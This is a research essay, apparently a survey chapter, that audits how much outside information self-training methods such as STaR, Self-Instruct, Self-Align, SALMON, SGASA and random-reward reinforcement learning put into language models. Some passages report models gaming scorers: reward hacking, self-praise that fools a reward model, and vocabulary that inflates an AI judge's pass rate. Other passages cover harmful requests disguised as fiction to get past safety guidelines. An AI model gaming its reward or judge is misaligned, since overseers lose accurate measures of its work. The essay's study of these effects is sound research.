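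The test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with a reward for an exactly matching answer. Training 13 parameters raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached 83% and 84%. The supervised runs were not self-training, because they used written answers from outside the model.

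The run used 7,500 problems, four samples per problem and three passes through the data. That produced 90,000 labels, which could supply at most 90,000 bits, more than 400 times the 208 bits (26 bytes) stored. The stored size is the stronger limit, because anyone with the original model, the random matrices and those 26 bytes can rebuild the trained model exactly. Whatever the training added, whether from the labels, the problems or the choice of the best of seven learning rates, has to fit in those 26 bytes.

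This looks like excellent evidence about the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not a base model. It had already gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and the 26 bytes do not include anything it learned there. Morris and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a relative without the "Instruct" label, in separate runs on harder problems. That model needed more trained numbers. Its GSM8K score rose from 65.5% to 72.5% with 196 of them and to 86.0% with 392.

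The 15-point gain also depends somewhat on the setup. In those separate runs, with a different setup, the untrained Instruct model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised this to 91.8%. Some of the original gain may reflect the format or length of the answers. But these can't explain all of it, at least not in a trivial sense, because the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised that average to 55.2%.

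The team suggests that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example towards longer answers. Their comparison of model families fits this. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. The reward was the same for both, so the difference must lie in the starting models. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

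### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure what a model lacks by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, which is a more general measure than the number of trained parameters. They define a task T by its inputs, how often each input occurs, its possible outputs and a scoring rule. They write C(T_δ | θ) for the complexity of reaching score δ when the program can read a model's weights θ, and C(T_δ) for the complexity without a model. No method can compute these lengths in general. A working program shows only that the complexity is no greater than that program's length, so every figure below is an upper bound. The team had no good estimate of C(T_δ), so it could not directly measure how much a model shortens the program.

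Some programs put examples or instructions into the prompt, some contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and the rest contained the weights of a small adapter. A program's length included its script and data but not the standard software libraries. The three tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase".

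Some of the programs were only about half a kilobyte long. One of 4,358 bits brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, while no pretrained model in the study had exceeded 29.6% without help. Another, of 3,992 bits, raised Olmo3-7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The bare scripts for such programs take up roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits, so only the remaining bits were specific to the task.

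The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed far more bits to reach its best scores, 5 million for 67.6% on GSM8K and 25 million for 68.5% on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. Post-training had in effect moved hundreds of kilobytes of program, or more, into the weights. Part of the drop in the program length needed may have occurred because the post-training data included training material for both tests.

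Given these results, the 26-byte update may be small because pretraining supplied nearly everything the model needed, or because an earlier round of post-training had already supplied most of it. A self-training test can distinguish these explanations only if it starts from the base model. The 5 million bits are also hard to compare with the 90,000-bit ceiling of Morris and colleagues' run, because the models differ and someone may yet find a much shorter program for Olmo3-7B.

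Another limitation is that the measure covers the finished program but not the search for it, so a short program may still have been hard to find. An adapter trained on 395,000 mathematics examples counts only for the size of its weights. Similarly, the 26 bytes took up to 90,000 labels to find.

### From few bits to little credit

A low ceiling on the bits a filter supplies limits what it can have taught. A 208-bit message can't hold English grammar or the multiplication table along with everything else needed to solve word problems. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, uses this limit to explain why reinforcement learning works only on models that are already strong. On its account, reinforcement learning can solve tasks a few bits away from the starting model but could not teach a language from scratch.

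According to the same essay, the reward's few bits can matter so much because all of them are about success at the task. Pretraining supplies far more information, but most of it is about predicting the next word, and success at a particular task depends on very little of it. This would also explain why reinforcement learning outperforms fine-tuning on kept samples, as it did in Chaudhry's puzzles, even though the kept samples contain many more bits.

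The size of an effect therefore need not match the number of bits the filter supplies. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a lemma about choosing among finished training runs. If a researcher uses a verifier to pick one of N trained models, then given those models, the pick is fully described by its position in the list, so it can reveal at most log₂ N bits about the verifier. Choosing among eight runs adds at most three bits, and Chaudhry's choice among nine training settings added at most 3.2. But the lemma does not limit how much better the chosen model can be. In the paper's words, "one bit can choose between a perfect and a poor candidate". Runs can differ widely in accuracy. When the team trained one model eight times with random rewards, only four runs reached 59% or more, from a start of 13.5%.

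Divergence has the same problem in the half-rude model, whose polite and rude copies each end up one bit away from the base model despite their opposite behavior. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about faulty scoring rules. A model may move far in a direction where the scores are accurate, or a short way onto an answer that exploits a scoring mistake. In one of Wahi's cases, a revised prompt raised the pass rate from an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favored, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

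A filter can change a model a great deal even when each label supplies very little information. The weak filter that kept 55% of polite answers and 45% of rude ones raised politeness from 2% to half in 20 rounds, yet each of its labels supplies only about 0.007 bits about politeness when half the samples are polite. A preference that nobody intended the judge to have could produce the same slight tilt, and knowing that each label carries at most one bit would not help anyone detect it.

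A high bit count is also a poor measure of influence. A filter that flips a fair coin for every sample produces labels with one bit of entropy each, but those labels contain no information about the answers.

### Information a model cannot use

All these counts use Claude Shannon's definition of information, which ignores the work of computing. For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97. In Shannon's sense, someone who knows the number gets zero bits from hearing the factors, even if they couldn't have factored it and so learned something.

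Mathematics problems have the same property. If X is a problem and Y is its only correct answer, then H(Y | X) = 0, meaning that no uncertainty about the answer remains once the problem is known. Mao and colleagues conclude that the useful question may be whether the model can extract the answer, not how much Shannon information training adds about it. They use V-information, which counts only the information that a specified family of predictors can use. Computation can add V-information by putting information already present into a form those predictors can use, although it cannot add Shannon information about the answer. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) builds on the same distinction and expresses the gap between delivered and usable information as a number of calls to a verifier.

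The count for Morris and colleagues' GSM8K filter therefore depends on who receives the information. The labels carry at most 90,000 bits. But they all derive from an answer key, and if every answer were a whole number below 1,000, the key would hold at most 75,000 bits. The key would add nothing for a reader with unlimited computing power, who could work out every answer from the problems. A model that solves three quarters of the problems would gain an amount somewhere in between, and that amount changes as the model learns.

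Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extend this point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short. Yet the trained network is large and plays better than any human. By the standard measures it learned almost nothing, which they consider plainly wrong. They propose a different measure, epiplexity, under which computation can create information. It measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and leaves out whatever looks random to that observer.

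AlphaZero is a hard case for dividing credit by counting bits. Its network had no pretraining, and its filter was little more than the rule for who wins. Neither contained the strategies in a usable form, and a vast amount of play produced them. Self-training a language model also takes a great deal of computation, in both sampling and training, and some of the resulting skill may come from that computation. One could still credit pretraining with whatever a base model would eventually work out by itself, but that depends on how one defines credit, which counting bits can't settle.

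The counts are most useful for behavior that takes many bits to specify. If a model could recite a thousand ten-digit phone numbers after a 208-bit update, the starting model must have held nearly all of them already, since the list contains about 33,000 bits. The same argument doesn't work for politeness, because one bit is enough to choose between polite and rude answers when the base model can write both.

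## What published self-training methods put into their filters

If one bit can choose between a polite model and a rude one, the number of labels doesn't measure how much a filter contributed, so we have to look at what researchers put into it. The papers behind the best-known methods usually record who wrote the samples, what sorted them, and how much human writing went in. Most of these researchers wanted to spend less on human annotation, not to find out what a base model contains, and they chose what to record with that goal in mind.

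### Answer keys and seed tasks

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early method called *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They started with GPT-J, a base model with six billion parameters, and 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They put ten worked examples in the prompt, each with reasoning before the answer, and had the model answer every question the same way. When an answer matched the known one, they added its reasoning to the training set. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on that set, had the new model answer the questions again, and repeated the cycle until accuracy stopped rising.

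The filter here is an answer key written by crowdworkers. With five options per question, it contains at most about 22,600 bits. It checks only the final choice, so bad reasoning that ends in a random guess passes one time in five.

The method also uses the answer key in a second way. After a wrong answer, the team showed the model the question again with the correct option marked and asked for reasoning that led to that option. They then deleted the hint from the training example, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". Unlike an ordinary filter, the hint can add reasoning that the model might never have produced on its own.

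STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy from 36.6% with worked examples alone to 72.5%. Fine-tuning GPT-J to give answers without reasoning reached 60.0%. Both kinds of training used known answers, so the extra 12.5 points must come partly from the reasoning, which the model wrote itself in a style set by ten human examples. Zelikman and colleagues note that the base model must beat chance in the first round, and that the method couldn't get started with the older and smaller GPT-2, even on arithmetic.

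*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) relies much less on its filter. The method was meant to teach GPT-3, then a plain base model, to follow instructions. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. To get a new instruction, they showed the model eight existing ones, six written by people and two by the model. The model then wrote inputs and answers for the new tasks, again with human-written examples in the prompt.

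The filter used a few mechanical rules to remove duplicates, answers that repeated the input, and instructions that mentioned things like images or were too long, too short, or too similar to earlier ones. None of these rules checked whether an answer was right. When one of the researchers reviewed 200 of the resulting examples, only 54% were valid in every part.

Training on this flawed collection of 52,445 instructions nevertheless raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of 119 unfamiliar tasks, measured by word overlap with reference answers. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human annotations, scored 40.8. This is fairly good evidence that the ability came from pretraining, since 175 examples and a duplicate check could hardly have taught GPT-3 to do 119 unfamiliar tasks. But part of the gain probably came from learning the format. Before this training, GPT-3 tended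 to ramble (it "does not know when to stop generation"), while every seed task showed an instruction followed by an answer that ended.

Later methods have continued to use those 175 tasks. *REFINE-AF* (2025) describes a method that starts from them and applies reinforcement learning from automated feedback to the Llama 2 and Mistral base models. Self-Align, described below, also uses them. When several methods bring out similar assistants from different base models, the similarity may partly reflect one university lab's idea of what people ask an assistant to do.

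### Constitutional AI and its earlier human feedback

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced human judgments of harmful answers with written principles. The model critiques its own answer against a principle and revises it, and the revised answers become training data. In a second stage, an AI judge uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from those comparisons.

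However, the method started from a model already trained to be helpful through reinforcement learning from human feedback, rather than from a base model. The reward model also combined AI comparisons for harmlessness with human comparisons for helpfulness. Human feedback therefore influenced both the model that wrote the samples and the filter that scored them.

Later researchers treated this as a shortcoming to fix. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* that self-criticism needs such a "warm-up", because a model has to be a tolerable assistant before its criticism is useful. Constitutional AI is good evidence that a trained assistant can apply written principles, but much weaker evidence of what a base model would do with them.

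### Self-Align from start to finish

Sun and colleagues tried to do without the warm-up in Self-Align. They turned the base model LLaMA-65b into an assistant called Dromedary.

To produce questions in the first step, the team took the 175 Self-Instruct tasks and added 20 prompts of their own, each for a type of question that a language model can't answer or is likely to get wrong, such as one about future events or one that needs legal expertise. LLaMA then wrote 267,597 questions from the Self-Instruct tasks and 99,121 from the added prompts, so about 27% of the questions targeted weaknesses that people had chosen in advance.

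In the second step, LLaMA answers each question after reading a long text that contains 16 principles. The team brainstormed these principles, drawing on Constitutional AI, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and research on prompting. For example, the assistant should discourage illegal or harmful activities, admit when it lacks knowledge, and present more than one side of a controversy. Five worked examples show how to apply the principles. In one, a user asks who will be president of the United States in 2025. The assistant first notes privately that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that principles 3, 7 and 12 apply, then tells the user that it cannot predict the answer and offers what it does know.

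The principles and exemplars in the prompt take up about 1,800 tokens and, like other seed demonstrations, affect the samples before any filtering. A self-training test that reported only the filter would omit them, even though the prompt probably matters more than the filter here.

The team then removed low-quality responses, keeping 258,878 of the 366,718, or about 71%. A filter this lenient can't change the mix much, because even if it discarded no good answers, their share of the responses could rise to at most about 1.4 times what it was.

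The third step is fine-tuning, which the team calls principle engraving. They deleted the principles, exemplars and private notes, then trained the original LLaMA on the remaining questions and answers. Afterwards the model answered in the same manner without instructions in the prompt. The training data also included 910 question-and-answer pairs, modified from Vicuna, another chatbot project, to help the model identify itself correctly.

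The resulting model was too brief and sometimes recited encyclopedia passages instead of answering. So in the fourth step, the team introduced its own preference for length by writing another prompt that encouraged longer answers. The model wrote 358,777 answers with this prompt, and the team trained the original LLaMA on them.

Sun and colleagues describe all this as "fewer than 300 lines of human annotations". The 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 exemplars add up to 216 items, but that count leaves out the 910 identity pairs and the prompt for longer answers. Even with those included, the total is tiny for its time, since InstructGPT used about 77,000 annotations.

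Even so, wording from the exemplars appears in Dromedary's answers. In the exemplar about the president, the assistant begins "As an AI language model", explains what it can't do, and continues with "However, I can give you the following information". When a user asks how to get into someone else's online accounts, Dromedary begins with the same phrase, declines, and continues, "However, I can offer the following information". It follows the same pattern when asked whether Asians can be trusted. LLaMA's pretraining data may well have contained such phrases, but a person put this one in front of every question.

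On a multiple-choice test where a model picks the better of two answers, LLaMA scored 83% on helpfulness, 72% on honesty and 71% on harmlessness. Self-Align raised these scores to 86%, 74% and 91% before the step for longer answers. The results partly fit the defenders' view, because the base model could already recognize a helpful answer most of the time. They also fit the objection, because the largest gain was in harmlessness, which the first principle and some of the seed prompts targeted.

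It is unknown which of the 16 principles mattered. The team left the experiment of adding and removing them to future work, but wrote that "[g]iven the small number of bits of information involved in these principles", those bits should be examined thoroughly.

### The human comparisons in SALMON

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Self-Align, added a trained filter. It first applied an improved Self-Align to a newer base model, LLaMA-2-70b, with 17 principles and six exemplars. This time the questions, about 150,000, came from existing collections. It then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that is given a list of principles along with each answer and scores the answer by how well it follows them. The finished assistant is Dromedary-2.

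To build the reward model, the team had their fine-tuned model write two answers to each of 9,800 questions and judge which one better satisfied a given principle. They trained the reward model on these judgments and the principles. In their comparison with other assistants, they list Dromedary-2 as using six human demonstrations and no human preference annotations.

Yet the training details mention 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection. Sun and colleagues used these, along with 160,000 comparisons from a Stanford collection, to pretrain their own reward model, "to enable better generalization for the reward model and prevent reward hacking". Reward hacking is when a model earns high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring. Sun and colleagues never say outright that the principle-following reward model started from this pretrained version, but it is hard to see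 what else the pretraining would have been for.

Their own tests, which measured how often different judges agreed with human choices between two answers, support that reading. When asked to pick the more harmless answer, the model that had supplied the synthetic verdicts agreed with people 54.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The reward model pretrained on the two comparison collections agreed 70.3% of the time, and the final reward model, given principles about safety, 71.2%. The final filter was thus far better at this task than the model whose verdicts it was trained on, and about as good as one trained on human comparisons. It helped that the test questions came from the same HH-RLHF collection as half of the pretraining data, but familiarity with those annotators' preferences is also information from outside the base model.

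The zero in the table seems to follow a convention of counting only annotations made for the model in question, since the same table counts the 1,418,091 preferences that Meta newly collected for LLaMA-2-Chat, the model's main rival. That is reasonable as a measure of annotation cost, but misleading as a measure of what went into the model, because it omits 160,000 human judgments.

The researchers also adjusted the filter during the work. In early runs the model learned to praise its own answers, give general advice instead of a solution, and add unnecessary lessons after solving a problem. The researchers noticed these habits in the outputs and wrote a new principle against each. They also added a bonus for answering in the user's language and another for length, reasoning that users tend to prefer longer answers and that their judge was sometimes too weak to identify the more helpful answer.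 For reasoning questions, they changed the length bonus to a penalty.

Before the reinforcement learning stage, Dromedary-2 began an answer about inflation and unemployment with "As an AI language model developed by the Self-Align team". The phrase clearly comes from the exemplars, since LLaMA-2 could not have learned from any pretraining corpus that this team had developed it.

### Methods that ask for less from outside

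In instruction backtranslation, another 2023 method, the model writes an instruction that each of a set of web documents could answer. Sun and colleagues report that its starting model had been trained on 3,200 seed examples. The method is usually grouped with self-training, but people wrote the answers and the model wrote only the instructions, so its results can't show that a base model would have written those answers itself.

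Self-Rewarding Language Models, published in 2024, uses the model being trained to score its own responses. This removes the separate reward model, but the method still relies on scoring instructions written by people and on human-written conversations for the initial fine-tuning.

Absolute Zero, from 2025, goes further and claims to need no outside data. The model invents programming problems and solves them, and a code executor checks the results by running the code. People still chose the kinds of problem and the rule that rewards problems of a suitable difficulty. The executor also brings in the rules of a programming language, much as AlphaZero was given the rules of its games. These rules are about as neutral as a filter's standards can be, since they contain no opinions about tone or morals. For the same reason, we can learn about reasoning from Absolute Zero, but little about whether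 a base model contains a polite assistant.

For conduct, the closest equivalent is to let the model write the principles. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (SGASA), by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), gives a model a small set of prompts labeled harmful or benign. The harmful requests are disguised as fiction or education, and the benign ones look similar. The model writes a guideline for telling them apart, tests it on more prompts it has generated, and rewrites it up to four times to correct its mistakes. It then keeps the version that scores best in its own evaluation. Finally, the model answers prompts with the guideline in view. A rule keeps only refusals of harmful prompts and answers to benign ones, and the model trains on these with the guideline removed.

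The labels mark which requests should be refused, and the guideline then puts that same standard into words. The model is also instructed to consider intent, target and how actionable a request is, rather than wording, when it writes the guideline. The models were Qwen3 reasoning models, not base models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the method needs no human-written policy or responses "beyond the seed labels".

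The table covers the five methods whose papers give the most detail. Its last column omits questions supplied without answers but includes STaR's questions, which came with answers.

| Method | Who wrote the training answers | What filtered or scored them | Source of the standard | Outside items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, Zelikman and colleagues | GPT-J, sometimes with the answer as a hint | Match with the known answer | Crowdworkers | 10 worked examples and 9,741 questions with answers |
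| Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues | GPT-3, with human-written examples in view | Rules on length, form and repetition | The research team | 175 tasks |
| Self-Align, Sun and colleagues | LLaMA-65b, with principles and exemplars in view | Removal of low-quality answers | The research team | 195 seed prompts, 16 principles, 5 exemplars and 910 identity pairs |
| SALMON, Sun and colleagues | LLaMA-2-70b, after Self-Align | Reward model, with bonuses for length and language | The research team and human annotators | 6 exemplars, 31 principles, 3 later principles and 320,000 comparisons, half of them from HH-RLHF |
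| SGASA, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, with its own guideline in view | Rule based on the harmful or benign label | Labels on the seed prompts | A small labeled set of prompts |

### What happens when the principles change

Swapping filters can show how much each part of a filter matters, which a list of the parts can't. SALMON came close to such a swap. It started three times from the LLaMA-2-70b base model, without the Self-Align stage, and ran 20 to 50 steps of reinforcement learning with principles about helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness.

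Swapping the principles moved scores in the expected directions on the same kind of multiple-choice test as before. Helpfulness principles gave 92% on helpfulness and 88% on harmlessness, while harmlessness principles gave 86% and 93%. But each category has only about 50 questions, so these gaps amount to two or three answers. The base model also started at 90% and 91%, which left little room for improvement. I would not put much weight on this result, also because the test measures whether a model recognizes the better answer, which is different from writing it.

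Changing a few lines of the reward model's instructions, without changing its weights, had a much larger effect. The team inserted a sentence of self-praise into a set of human comparisons to mislead the reward model. With principles about helpfulness, the reward model agreed with the human choice 17.3% of the time. With principles such as "The AI should avoid commenting its own response", it agreed 89.8% of the time.

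SGASA includes a test in which models swap guidelines. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model tested, scored 0.707 on a set of disguised requests with no guideline. The score averages safe handling of harmful prompts and willingness to answer benign ones. It rose to 0.776 with Qwen3-4B's own guideline and to 0.928 with one written by the larger Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-4B's guideline advised answering as usual when a prompt was clearly fictional, but fiction is the disguise that attackers use. Qwen3-8B's guideline called for refusing certain requests "even in a fictional context".

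The small model could evidently apply a distinction that it had failed to write down itself. Of the 22 points gained, 15 came from a text that another model wrote. A defender of the self-training test can say that the small model had the ability all along, but a researcher who tried only the model's own guideline would have concluded that it had little of it.

Principles can also make no difference. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3 models with two variants of Self-Align. On the same disguised requests, the 8B model scored 0.726 before training, 0.726 after one variant and 0.699 after the other. These models had already gone through extensive post-training, so general advice about ethics may have added nothing new, whereas a guideline about this particular trick did.

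### Does a principle teach or only point?

Few of these papers claim to have used no human supervision, so it would be unfair to treat the audit as a refutation of them. Self-Instruct calls its method "almost annotation-free", and Self-Align and SALMON describe their supervision as minimal. People who cite such results later are usually the ones who make the stronger claim that whatever emerges must have come from pretraining.

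They can also argue that a principle contains little information. The instruction to discourage harmful activities doesn't include a list of those activities, the reasons they are harmful or examples of how to decline gracefully. A model that had never read about burglary or poison couldn't apply it. On this view, 16 sentences were enough for Self-Align because the model had already learned during pretraining what they refer to.

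There is good evidence for part of this. LLaMA could pick the more helpful of two answers 83% of the time before anyone gave it a principle. The limits of self-criticism are further evidence. A principle such as "be accurate" can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and Tayal and colleagues conclude from their survey that a model's own feedback can't identify what is missing when a mistake comes from a gap in its knowledge. They also report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots.

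These prompts contain facts as well as pointers. The Self-Align prompts state facts about a particular system, including the date when its knowledge ends, its inability to look things up and the name of its developer. The answer key in STaR also supplies facts. The worked exemplars do some of both, because they point to a familiar kind of helpful reply and supply its opening words.

A model that understands a principle generally understands its opposite too, so even a filter that only draws on what the model already knows has to specify which one to follow. SALMON depends on the model understanding both. For each principle used to train the reward model, the team wrote a negative version. The principle that the response should address the task efficiently, for example, was paired with one that it "should circumvent directly addressing the task". The team reversed some principles at random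 during training, which could change the preferred answer. In one of their examples, the reward model learns to prefer the less ethical of two answers because the ethical principle is among those reversed. The model could understand both versions because of its pretraining, and the team chose the positive ones to train the assistant.

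## Training with random rewards or random selection

SALMON and SGASA replaced one written standard with another, so every run still followed somebody's idea of a good answer. A random-reward control removes the standard. The researcher repeats a training run with the same base model, prompts and number of updates, but chooses at random which samples to reinforce. Bad answers are as likely to be reinforced as good ones, so any gain in this run can't come from the filter's judgment.

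Training with random rewards or random selection produces gains of more than twenty percentage points in some models, though one would expect a gain of about zero. Researchers debating the cause have found several other ways for information to get into a self-training test.

### What a coin toss should do

The simplest version is to fine-tune on randomly selected samples. Under the odds rule, a random filter has a/b = 1, so the odds of each behavior stay the same, apart from chance variation. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are polite and a researcher keeps 1,000 answers at random. About 20 of them will be polite, usually between 11 and 29, so the next model will be polite between 1.1% and 2.9% of the time. A filter with a/b = 18 would raise that to 27%.

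These chance changes accumulate over many rounds, a process population geneticists call drift. After 20 rounds, the rate will typically be about two percentage points away from where it started. After a couple of hundred, one kind of answer will probably have disappeared from the samples by chance, and the model will be always polite or always rude. The probability that it ends up always polite is 2%, the same as the share of polite answers at the start, so in this setting the probability depends only on the base model.

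Reinforcement learning is less tidy because it also pushes answers down. If four samples get the random rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0, the training program makes the first and third more probable and the other two less probable. The rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1 were equally likely and would have produced the opposite update, so the average update is zero. Mao and colleagues prove this and also work out how widely the updates scatter around zero for a given prompt:

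covariance of the update = (a/G) · F

Here G is the number of samples per prompt, and a is the probability that their rewards are not all equal, which is 7/8 for four samples. The Fisher matrix F measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's answers are to small changes in its weights. The coin determines whether the weights move one way or the opposite way. How far they tend to move, and along which directions, depends on the model and the prompt.

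Updates that average to zero can still change a model's behavior on average. If a small step in one direction raises accuracy by three points and the opposite step lowers it by one, choosing between them at random raises accuracy by one point on average. With other numbers, it would lower accuracy, so only experiments can show what happens in a real model.

### A gain of 21 points

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with a result in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems. Its accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points with rewards for correct answers and by 21.4 points with random rewards.

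Rewarding answers that matched a wrong label also helped, by about 24 points. This is a different kind of control from the random-reward run, though the two are sometimes grouped together. Rewarding wrong answers consistently requires identifying which answers are wrong, so this reward, unlike a random one, carries information about correctness, with the sign reversed.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards. Even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

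Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the model reasoned in computer code in about 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% after training with spurious rewards. Answers with code were also more often correct. The rewards were not designed to favor code. The increase seems to support crediting pretraining, but it needs an explanation, since random rewards should have discouraged code as often as they encouraged it.

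### Clipping, memory or strength

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the bias to the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimization uses clipping, which limits how much an update can gain by changing a token's probability. With the usual setting of 0.2, there is no incentive to raise a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. A token at 50% can rise by 10 percentage points before it reaches this limit, while a token at 1% can rise by only 0.2 points. Because clipping leaves common tokens more room to rise than rare ones, training with random rewards could favor whatever the model already does most.

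Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by turning clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still often improved, and it sometimes declined when clipping was on. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training. By their calculation, the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping altered. So small a correction seems unlikely to produce a 21-point gain, though Chen and colleagues found that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied over time.

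Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems in pretraining. Researchers can check for this by showing a model the first 60% of a problem's text and asking for the rest. In figures collected by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems this way, and Llama3.1-8B only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the pretraining data, and found that only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internal workings and argues that random rewards switch it from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

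If this is right, the gain still came from pretraining, but it isn't mathematical reasoning. When a self-training test uses a benchmark the model saw in pretraining, the model may just be recalling the benchmark.

Chen and colleagues doubt that contamination fully explains the gains and point to the strength of the model instead. They trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, before the unclipped training became unstable and the score crashed. A smaller Qwen model, possibly just as contaminated as the larger one, did not improve in the same way. On harder competition problems, the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself fluctuated without improving. This is decent evidence that contamination is not sufficient for a gain, but it doesn't show that contamination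 is unnecessary, because Chen and colleagues say the models behind R1-Distill-Llama-8B were contaminated on MATH-500 too.

Their theory of why strength helps has a gap. Suppose n of the G samples for a problem are correct. A correct reward would give those samples a combined advantage over the group's average of

n(G − n)/G

When n of G samples are correct, the correct reward gives the correct answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G. With 16 samples, this is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Chen and colleagues calculate how much of this advantage random rewards destroy on average, and call the loss damage. The expected damage is smaller at 14 correct than at 8, so stronger models lose less. But it always equals the whole advantage, so random rewards do not reinforce correct answers on average in either strong or weak models. A further theorem divides the loss between rewarded wrong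 answers and unrewarded right ones, without changing the total. The theory explains fairly well why training is steadier in strong models, but much less well why they improve.

The model may also have been better at the start than its score suggested. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several reported gains from reinforcement learning, including these, rest on weak measurements of the original model. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues provide some support for this objection in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, where they describe a "spurious prompt" that improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. That is close to the effect of random rewards, without any training. The two improvements may not involve the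 same problems, but a researcher who measured only the default prompt could easily conclude that a badly prompted model needed training.

Gupta and Joshi call the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. On the credit question, the researchers disagree only about whether the benchmark measured a common habit, a memorized answer or an ability hidden by a poor prompt. All three were in the model before training started.

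### The same coin at different points in pretraining

Mao and colleagues treat the random-reward run as a measuring instrument. Their first step is a theorem about what the instrument excludes. If each reward is an independent coin toss, then

I(R; C | H, X) = 0

where R is the reward, C is whether the answer was correct, X is the problem and H is everything that has happened in training so far. In words, someone who knows the problem and the history learns nothing about the answer's correctness from seeing its reward.

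The theorem also holds for the whole run. Two runs that start from the same weights and use the same random numbers will produce identical models even if their answer keys are opposite, so that every answer correct under one key is wrong under the other. Because the training program never uses the key, both runs draw the same samples, get the same coin flips and make the same update at the first step, and the same is true at every later step.

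The guarantee fails if correctness influences anything else, such as when to stop or which run to report. Picking the best of eight runs adds only a few bits, but even those can make a large difference. Mao and colleagues also chose some settings after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, and they acknowledge that the theorem "does not erase that history".

The team applied the method to OLMo-2-1124-7B, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout its training. Its pretraining covers 3,896 billion tokens, mostly from the web. A shorter stage, called mid-training, then uses selected, more task-focused text. At each of 37 checkpoints, the team ran 500 updates on arithmetic word problems generated from templates, then tested the model on 200 new problems. They did this four times with correct rewards and eight times with random ones. The table shows the gains at five of the checkpoints,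 in percentage points.

| Checkpoint | Score before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Final scores, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 0% to 2% |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 2% to 13% |
| Mid-training, 5 billion tokens | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 2.5% to 77.5% |
| Mid-training, 13 billion tokens | 19.0% | +80.4 | −11.8 | 0% to 20% |
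| Mid-training, 50 billion tokens | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 | 0% to 23.5% |

Mao and colleagues describe three stages in a model's training. At an early checkpoint the model is dormant, and neither correct nor random rewards help. Later it becomes receptive, and correct rewards produce large gains while random ones do little. In mid-training it becomes autodidactic, or self-taught, and random rewards can also produce large gains.

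The first two stages are clear in the data, but the evidence for the third is much weaker. Training with random rewards gained more than ten points on average at only three of the twelve mid-training checkpoints, and it lowered scores at others. The average of 26.8 points in the table comes from only four of the eight runs, and two of the others fell to 5% or below. It would be fairer to say that random rewards start to have large effects, both good and bad, in mid-training.

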